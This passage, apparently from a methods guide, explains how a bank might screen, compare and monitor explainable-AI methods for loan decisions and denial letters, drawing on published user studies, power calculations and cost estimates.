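The remaining candidates are screened with a simulated user of the kind Chen and colleagues proposed, using labels from the task in step 1. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried such a screen on the Feedzai fraud task, which already had human results. The simulated users received each transaction's 112 features, the model's score and, in three arms, the six most important features according to an explanation method. The table shows the percentage of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

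| Explanation | Model alone | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| LIME | 16.4 | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

Martin and colleagues found no statistical difference between having any of the explanations and having none, for either the agents or the analysts. They call this initial evidence for screening before a user study, but it is weak evidence because the uncertainty ranges were wide and two noisy experiments can easily both show no difference. If every candidate fails a screen, it makes more sense to return to the list and look for a method better suited to the task than to test the least bad one.

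The model's own losses ranged from 10.2% to 16.4% because each arm used different transactions. LIME may have come last with both agents and analysts simply because its transactions were harder. Using the same cases in every arm avoids this problem. Ma and colleagues did so by drawing every participant's cases from the same 200 profiles.

Martin and colleagues also checked for parroting, in which an agent copies the model's score and ignores everything else. They ruled it out because the agents with explanations outperformed the model alone. But the agent without explanations did too, so the improvement could have come from the transaction data. A more direct check is to shuffle the explanations between cases and retrain the agent. If the agent's accuracy doesn't fall, it wasn't using the explanations.

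A screen can also test the study design. When Martin and colleagues showed the agent only the score and explanation, without the transaction, its losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore work faster from TreeInterpreter's six features than from all 112, though only a user study could confirm this.

The bank would then usually do better to shortlist the highest scorer of each kind than the four highest scorers overall, because a proxy's errors are more likely to cancel out when comparing methods of the same kind than methods of different kinds. Methods of different kinds are also more likely to produce differences large enough for a study to detect. The shortlist might include a SHAP list, a counterfactual, a short rule and a comparison with a typical approved applicant.

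### Three arms that the screen can't remove

The first is a control arm with no explanation, which should still show the model's output if the other arms do. In the German credit study by Ma and colleagues, people were 49.7% accurate with the applicant's details alone, 62.4% with the model's prediction added, and 60.2% with the prediction and a LIME explanation. If the study had compared the LIME arm only with the details alone, LIME would have seemed to add more than 10 points, but all of that gain came from the prediction.

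The second is a simple baseline that shows examples of what the model does. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed that such a baseline can be hard to beat. They created Two4Two, which generates artificial images of two kinds of block-shaped animal, and trained a classifier to tell the animals apart. Participants judged whether each of five attributes, such as leg position, colour and background, was relevant to the classifier. The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted into columns by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal or the other.

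People were right 80.8% of the time with the grid and 84.5% with counterfactual images, a difference that was not significant. With automatically discovered concepts, they were right only 32.2% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the grid, counterfactual images would have looked very effective, because the only other method in the comparison scored 52 points lower.

The counterfactuals helped with some attributes, raising accuracy on colour from 59.2% to 82.3%, but they lowered accuracy on the background from 95.8% to 79.0%. The counterfactual images changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. For the bank, the equivalent of the grid would be a few invented applications, ordered from clear refusals to clear approvals.

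The third, included to test the screen, is a method that passed the minimum checks but that the simulated user ranked last. If the bank tests only high-scoring methods, it can't learn whether low scores predict poor results with users, and the results it does get will understate the quality of the screen. In the ten-candidate model, a proxy with a correlation of 0.7 across all ten methods has a correlation of only about 0.5 among the four it ranks highest.

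With four shortlisted methods, these requirements bring the study to seven arms. An eighth arm with a placebic explanation would be useful because it would show how much of a gain comes from simply having text there.

### How many people each arm needs

For a comparison between two arms of equal size, the approximate number of people per arm is

n = 2 × (2.49 × SD / difference)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of individual scores and the difference is the smallest gain the study should detect. The 2.49 gives a one-tailed test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting that gain (its power). Baer and colleagues planned their experiment on heat maps with an SD of 17.3 percentage points, which they got by treating every average score from 35% to 95% as equally likely. Fifty people per arm could then detect 8.6 points.

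Their participants' scores varied more than this when the explanations were fully correct (SD 23.7 points), because some participants worked out the AI's rule and others kept guessing. At that SD, detecting a difference of 8.6 points takes about 94 people per arm. A good explanation may well produce the most varied scores, so a sample size based on the spread in a control group can be too small.

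The next table divides a fixed pool of 200 people among different numbers of arms. A study with twelve arms would include all ten candidates from the earlier model, the control and the simple baseline.

| Arms | People per arm | Detectable difference, SD 17.3 | Detectable difference, SD 23.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 8.6 points | 11.8 points |
| 7 | 29 | 11.4 points | 15.6 points |
| 12 | 17 | 14.9 points | 20.4 points |

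Four arms give the most precise comparisons but allow only one survivor. With more arms, the bank can gain some precision by enlarging the control arm, since every method is compared with it. If 350 people are split equally between seven arms, the study can detect a gain of 8.6 points over the control. With about 101 people in the control arm and 41 in each of the others, it can detect a gain of 7.9 points, though comparisons between two methods become slightly less precise.

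Most published studies are smaller than this. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found an average of 95 participants per study; 81 had fewer than 100. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had 38 participants in three groups. For its first hypothesis, that sample gave adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.86 standard deviations. The observed difference was 0.59, and the researchers describe the work as exploratory.

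Others plan with a conventional effect size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a "medium" effect of f = 0.25 and calculated that six conditions needed 53 people each. The effect size f is the standard deviation (SD) of the conditions' true averages divided by the SD of individual scores. If individual scores have an SD of 17.3 points, an f of 0.25 means the averages have an SD of 4.3 points. The bank would do better to start from the gain it wants, because the conventional effect size is unrelated to what a better letter is worth.

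### What the study costs and when screening pays

Baer and colleagues paid participants £3 each. Crowd workers hired at that price can reasonably stand in for applicants reading a letter, but not for loan officers. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of a loan officer's time costs the bank £60. The table shows the cost of detecting a difference of 8.6 points.

| Arms | People, SD 17.3 | Crowd workers | Loan officers | People, SD 23.7 | Crowd workers | Loan officers |
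|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | £600 | £12,000 | 376 | £1,128 | £22,560 |
| 7 | 350 | £1,050 | £21,000 | 658 | £1,974 | £39,480 |
| 12 | 600 | £1,800 | £36,000 | 1,128 | £3,384 | £67,680 |

At the lower standard deviation, cutting twelve arms to seven saves £750 with crowd workers and £15,000 with loan officers. If building the screen takes £4,000 of an analyst's time, it loses £3,250 overall in the crowd workers' study and saves £11,000 in the loan officers' study.

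Screening also affects the quality of the final choice. Suppose again that usefulness in the ten-candidate model has a standard deviation of 4 points across methods, but that the study is now noisy, with an individual SD of 17.3 points. The bank picks the candidate with the best study result. The next table shows how many points more useful that candidate would be, on average, than the mean of the original ten.

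| Design | 200 people in total | 50 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve arms, no screen | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Seven arms, useless screen (r = 0) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Seven arms, weak screen (r = 0.3) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Seven arms, strong screen (r = 0.7) | 4.9 | 5.2 |

With 200 people, the weak screen makes the final choice neither better nor worse, because measuring the remaining methods more precisely offsets the loss of some good ones. A screen with a correlation below about 0.3, which includes many of the standard metrics tested so far, would make the choice worse. With 50 people per arm, testing all ten candidates improves the choice by less than a point compared with the weak screen. The extra testing costs £750 for the letters, which is probably worth it, and £15,000 for the loan officers, which may not be.

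So if the bank has about ten distinct candidates and can use crowd workers, it should probably test them all. Screening makes more sense when participants are scarce or expensive, when the list is much longer, or when earlier studies have shown that the proxy works.

Ma and colleagues had a budget of $2,000, which paid for 371 crowd workers in twelve arms of about 30. Six arms used the German credit data, and the other six used criminal records to predict reoffending. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% across the credit arms, but only from 53% to 58% across the reoffending arms.

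From these results, Ma and colleagues calculated that a study with 80% power would need 154 people for the credit task and 22,395 for the reoffending task. At the roughly $5.40 per person their own study cost, the reoffending study would cost about $120,000. The credit figure is probably too low for comparing explanations, because it includes the arm without the model's prediction, where accuracy was lowest. If they had spent the whole budget on one task, each arm would have had about 62 people. At an SD of 17.3 points, that would have lowered the detectable difference from about 11 points to under 8.

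Payments to participants in the main study are only part of the cost. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including pilots and software licences, but estimate that repeating their studies would cost about £2,500 without licences. They also excluded 20% of completed responses in their main study, mostly for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. At that rate, the bank would have to recruit 63 people to keep 50.

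### Pilot before filing the plan

A pilot should show whether the study can produce an informative result. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots. They learned that participants would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so asking about fitness for use could not test understanding. They also ran a separate study of 50 people to see how well the baseline worked alone. Only 49% of the valid participants recognised that colour mattered, which left room for a better explanation to improve the result.

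The bank should check that its control arm leaves the same room for improvement. If all participants are guessing even with an expert-written explanation, the task or the instructions need revising.

Asking pilot participants to think aloud can reveal why they misread an explanation, but it can also change their behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar plates, as participants in the prediction task had. Participants who did the decision task silently had preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. The bank should therefore use these sessions to fix wording, not to drop an arm.

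A small pilot also gives a poor estimate of the SD. Ma and colleagues piloted their study with ten people, which is enough to find a broken page. But if ten people's scores have an SD of 17.3 points, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 32. The bank can plan for a high SD, or check the overall SD partway through the study without looking at which arm is scoring higher.

### Rules to settle before the study

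Baer et al., Ma et al. and Sixt et al. all preregistered their studies, filing a dated plan before collecting data. A bank that screens candidates first should also preregister the screening rule, before it computes any scores. The plan should name the metrics and their settings, the simulated user and its training data, the pass marks, the number of methods to shortlist and the way to break ties. Otherwise, someone who favours SHAP can try several metrics and report the one that puts SHAP on the shortlist. The plan for the human study should state the main outcome to be measured, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the statistical tests.

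Testing more methods raises the chance of finding a gain that isn't there. If five useless methods are each tested against the control at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success can be as high as 23%. With ten methods, it can reach 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. To detect 8.6 points at an SD of 17.3, the bank would then need about 81 people per arm for five comparisons and 95 for ten, instead of 50. A shorter list therefore reduces both the number of arms and the number of people needed in each.

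Researchers differ on when to correct for multiple comparisons. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) lowered its significance threshold to 1.25% because it tested several hypotheses, which raised the required sample for four groups from about 180 to 244. Baer and colleagues made no correction for their five comparisons, reasoning that each answered a separate question. That reasoning doesn't suit the bank, which would announce whichever method did best. The bank can choose the method with the highest average without a statistical test, but it needs the correction, or a new group of participants, before it claims that the method works better than giving no explanation.

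Stopping weak arms early can save some money. Suppose the bank plans 50 people per arm, looks at the results after 20, and stops any method that is behind the control. It would stop a useless method half the time, each time saving 30 people's participation, or £1,800 in loan officers' time. But about 18% of the time it would also stop a method that truly raises accuracy by 5 points, because 20 people per arm give a noisy comparison. If the bank stops only methods that trail the control by more than 3 points, it would stop the good method about 7% of the time and the useless one about 29% of the time.

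Dropping arms for poor results doesn't raise the chance of a false positive, provided that the surviving arms keep their planned size and the final test stays the same. Stopping early to declare a winner requires a stricter threshold, because checking five times at the ordinary 5% level, after each fifth of the data, raises that chance to about 14%. The control arm has to keep recruiting until the end so that every comparison involves people from the same period. The low-ranked method should also stay in the study, because dropping it after 20 people would leave little evidence about whether the benchmark screen works. The surviving methods' results will look slightly better than they should, since a method with an unlucky start would have been dropped.

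### Use the results to test the screen

After the study, the bank can compare each method's screening score with its human result. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend this kind of check. They propose testing whether properties such as stability and sparsity are useful for each task, and using a metric as a proxy only once human results support it.

One study can't measure the correlation well, because with five candidates the observed correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Whether the low-ranked method wins is a more direct signal. In the ten-candidate model with 50 people per arm, it has a 20% chance of beating all four survivors if the screen is useless, about 9% if the correlation is 0.3, and about 1% if it is 0.7. A win would therefore be strong evidence against a correlation of 0.7, but would hardly distinguish a weak screen from a useless one. A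 loss would be much weaker evidence, because the low-ranked method usually loses even when the screen is useless.

If the bank replaces a failed screen with whichever metric would have picked the winner, that metric may have matched by chance. With ten unrelated, worthless metrics and five candidates, there is an 89% chance that at least one metric ranks the winner first. The study's results can suggest a new screening rule, but testing that rule requires another study on the same task, with the new ranking recorded before the first participant starts.

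## Choosing a method for applied users when no study is planned

Many teams give explanations to analysts, clinicians or customers without running a user study, and some also skip checks that take less work. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

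The bank can fill part of this gap by running a benchmark on its own model and past applications. The benchmark can show whether a method gives the same reasons every time, works fast enough, and picks out factors that change the model's output more than random ones do. The results apply only to that version of the model and that kind of applicant, so the bank has to repeat the benchmark whenever it retrains the model.

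The same benchmark can't show that loan officers will make better decisions, because it doesn't involve anyone making decisions. Shipping the top-scoring method on the assumption that it helps them most is risky. When the benchmark is a weak proxy for how much a method helps, the top scorer is worse than the average candidate about a third of the time. All the candidates may also be worse than no explanation.

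### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on a real fraud-review task at Feedzai. A deployed model scores an online retailer's orders for fraud, and human analysts review the orders with uncertain scores. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 such past orders. For 200 orders, they saw only the order's details, and for another 200 they also saw the model's risk score. For the remaining 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which computes attributions for decision-tree models. Each explanation listed six features in the same format.

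A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with a different design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They recruited the same three analysts and gave them 500 orders per arm. The table shows both sets of results, with accuracy and lost revenue as percentages and time in seconds per order.

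| Shown with the order's details | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
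| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

In 2021, the score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51% (p = 0.08, significant at the 10% level both studies used). Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, although none of the gains over the score alone was significant. Analysts were also significantly faster with every explanation than with the order's details alone. A team that wanted to ship an explanation could have cited these results in support.

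Amarasinghe and colleagues objected that the test differed from the analysts' real work. Half of the test orders were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the orders analysts normally review. The analysts could not escalate a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they normally would. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but the researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times the order's value, while blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. The 2022 experiment corrected all three problems. It also added two placebo arms, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the last digits of an internet address.

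This time the score raised accuracy and cut the average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. No explanation improved decisions significantly over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds. Lost revenue was about the same with random features as with real explanations. But the analysts felt sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, and 24% of the time with the score alone.

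The 2022 results also show that accuracy can be misleading. Approving every order would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any arm. LIME had the highest accuracy, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have picked it, but it also had the largest loss. This happened because analysts using LIME blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught only 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% using the score alone. The differences between explanation methods were not significant, so these results don't prove that LIME is the worst of the three.

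Both experiments had only three participants, who saw the arms in a fixed order. Practice could explain some of the differences, and SHAP may have looked slow in 2022 because the analysts saw it before the other explanations. Even so, the effect of the score on accuracy reversed when the cases became more realistic. If an experiment with real analysts and real orders can mislead, an informal trial on unusual cases certainly can.

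Other tests with professionals give no stronger support for shipping an explanation by default. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found higher confidence but no gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own judgement alone, so the model's prediction could account for the whole improvement. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, compared pairs of explanations of loan decisions, but the experiment measured which explanations they preferred rather than the decisions they made.

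### Aids for matching a method to a need

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) provides two templates and a questionnaire meant to help a team choose. One template is an identity card for a method. It records practical facts such as the data the method accepts, whether it needs the training data, and how far chance affects its output. The other template describes what the user needs. The questionnaire includes questions about what the user wants to do with the explanation, how much time they have to read it, and which features or other customers' records the team may not reveal.

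An expert still has to match the cards, because a need can depend on several properties, each of which may also serve other needs. Vermeire and colleagues had not yet validated the approach with users. The questions can still help eliminate methods before any scoring. If the bank can't show applicants other customers' records, it can drop methods that explain a refusal by pointing to similar cases.

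Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, turned an existing list of 34 criteria into a benchmark checklist and applied it to models that classify film reviews. Their results show why a team should rerun a benchmark at the size of its own problem. With the 100 most common words as features, LIME scored 0.94 for faithfulness and SHAP scored −0.10. With 1,000 words, LIME scored 0.91 and SHAP scored 0.78, but SHAP took 40 seconds per explanation and LIME took one second. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than 64 GB of memory and could not finish.

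Cesarini and colleagues also had 42 people classify reviews with and without explanations from four methods. Anchors did best on response time, which they treated as the measure of usefulness. Yet only one of 39 people chose its explanation as the most trustworthy, while 27 chose a list of words from a logistic regression. The researchers don't report whether the explanations made people's answers more accurate, so the faster responses may not mean that Anchors helped.

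Other tools automate the search. With AutoXAI, which Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) present in *Why Should I Choose You?*, the user picks a type of explanation and gives each desired property a weight. The software tries many settings of each suitable method and ranks the results by

total = average of (weight × standardised score).

Cugny and colleagues give the example of an imaginary doctor who wants explanations of a model that predicts how diabetes will progress. The weights are 1 for robustness, 2 for faithfulness and 0.5 for brevity. A LIME explanation with a single feature ranks first, with a score of (1 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023. A version with three features scores 1.019, and would rank first if the weight on brevity were 0.4. They suggest that the doctor look at explanations of different lengths before choosing one.

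*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) searches over 11 methods for explaining why a model matched a social media post to a fact-checked claim. It scores each method by averaging faithfulness and plausibility, which is how closely the explanation overlaps with the words that human annotators highlighted. The leading methods were almost equally faithful, so plausibility decided the winner. At the bank, a similar search could favour reasons that staff expect to see over a quirk that the model uses.

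*VirtualXAI* (2025) describes a tool that looks for previously benchmarked datasets similar to the user's and recommends the methods that scored well on them. This saves computation, but the user still needs to check the recommended method on their own model. *iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that instead stores past uses of explanations, along with feedback from the people who received them. Most of the stored cases come from published papers. The researchers tested the platform with six people who design AI systems, asking whether it was easy to use and fit for its purpose.

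Of these aids, the checklist came closest to being tested on users' results, but the test measured speed and not accuracy. A team can use the aids to organise its choice, but their recommendations are not evidence that users will benefit.

### A procedure for choosing

A team that must ship something can still avoid the worst mistakes:

1. Write down who will read the explanation, what they will do with it and what they are not allowed to see.
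2. Score the candidates on the deployed model and recent cases, with random explanations as a baseline.
3. Reject any method that fails a minimum check.
4. Among methods with nearly equal scores, take the simplest.
5. Compare it with giving no explanation, and ship it only if there is a specific reason to.
6. Watch a handful of real users try it, then monitor decisions after release.

For the denial letters, suppose the bank scores three methods on 2,000 recent refusals. The single-change method replaces the applicant's value on one factor at a time with that of a barely approved applicant, then lists the four factors whose replacement lowers the risk score most. Software measures faithfulness by changing all four listed factors together and recording how much of the gap to the approval threshold disappears. The figures are invented.

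| Method | Same four reasons when rerun | Gap closed | Seconds per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 81% | 0.2 |
| LIME | 74% | 77% | 1.1 |
| Single changes | 100% | 80% | 0.1 |
| Random reasons | 0% | 22% | 0 |

LIME fails because one applicant in four would get a letter with different reasons if the bank ran LIME again. The bank could try LIME with more altered copies of each record and drop it if the reasons still change.

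SHAP and the single-change method are one point apart. If that difference moves by two points between samples of refusals, the bank should treat it as a tie. The single-change method is simpler, since a compliance officer can check any reason by changing one value and rerunning the model. But when an applicant has two factors that would each trigger the same penalty, it misses the penalty, because changing one factor leaves the other in place. The bank should therefore also change factors in pairs and count how often the single-change method misses a penalty this way. If it is common, the bank should use SHAP, because leaving a real reason out of the letter is worse than using a more complex method.

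The law requires the letters to give reasons, but loan officers should see only the model's score by default, with an explanation added only if there is evidence that it helps them. A clear statement of the model's confidence may be more useful. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) asked 139 people to judge whether an image classifier had been right. Participants saw the image, its true label, and either a heat map or the classifier's confidence in its top three answers. They judged correctly 70% of the time with the confidence scores, 60% with Grad-CAM, and between 53% and 58% with four other kinds of heat map. The task suits confidence scores because low confidence is a sign of a possible error, but loan officers also have to decide when to overrule the model.

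Next, the bank can ask five or so recently refused applicants to read a letter and say what they would do first. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a reason, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will. If only 10% would, the chance falls to 41%. Five people are too few to show that one letter works better than another.

Talking to a few users can also reveal problems that no metric covers. After the 2022 fraud experiment, one analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues about working faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another had carefully double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier orders, and one asked for all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. The bank might help its loan officers more by rearranging the screen than by switching from LIME to SHAP.

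### Watching decisions after release

Before release, the bank should record how long loan officers take on each case, how often they overrule the model and how often they refer a case to someone senior. It should also decide what would make it withdraw the explanation, such as a 10% rise in decision time with no fall in errors.

Comparing the months before and after release can mislead, because interest rates, applicants and the model may also change. The bank can avoid this by showing the explanation for a random half of applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overrulings from 10% to 12%, it needs about 3,800 applications in each half, which a large lender could collect quickly.

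If two explanation methods tie on the bank's benchmark and both meet the legal standard, the bank could compare them fairly by randomising between them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in live college admissions, which randomised which of two models' scores the admissions staff saw. The models were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The experiment was ethically acceptable because no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse, and the same reasoning would apply to the bank's two methods.

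More overrulings are good only if the officers are correcting mistakes. The lender can check this against repayment records for approved loans, but those records take months or years to arrive and don't exist for refused applicants. In the meantime, a senior officer could review a random sample of decisions made with and without explanations, without being told which were which.

For the letters, the bank can count how many applicants call to ask what a reason means, how many correct an error in their credit file, and how many reapply successfully within a year. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the letters are clear, since an applicant who misunderstands a letter may never realize it.

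### When to run a study after all

The bank needs a study if it wants to claim that explanations improve decisions, or if it plans to remove a safeguard because of them, such as a second review of large loans. It also needs one if monitoring would reveal harm too late. For example, a hospital should not wait for patients' outcomes to learn that an explanation makes doctors trust wrong diagnoses. The bank may also need a study if two of five people in a trial misread the explanation, especially if new wording doesn't fix the problem.

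A study sometimes costs less than choosing the wrong explanation method. If SHAP slowed loan officers by 16 seconds per case, as it did the fraud analysts, 100,000 applications a year would take 444 extra hours. At £60 an hour, that is almost £27,000 a year, more than twice the £12,000 in officers' time that a four-arm study would cost. The bank could adapt the design of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), in which participants decide on loan requests with no AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four types of explanation.

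Comparing two versions of the letters with 50 crowd workers each, at £3 per person, would cost only £300 in payments, so the bank should probably run that study even if it had planned none.
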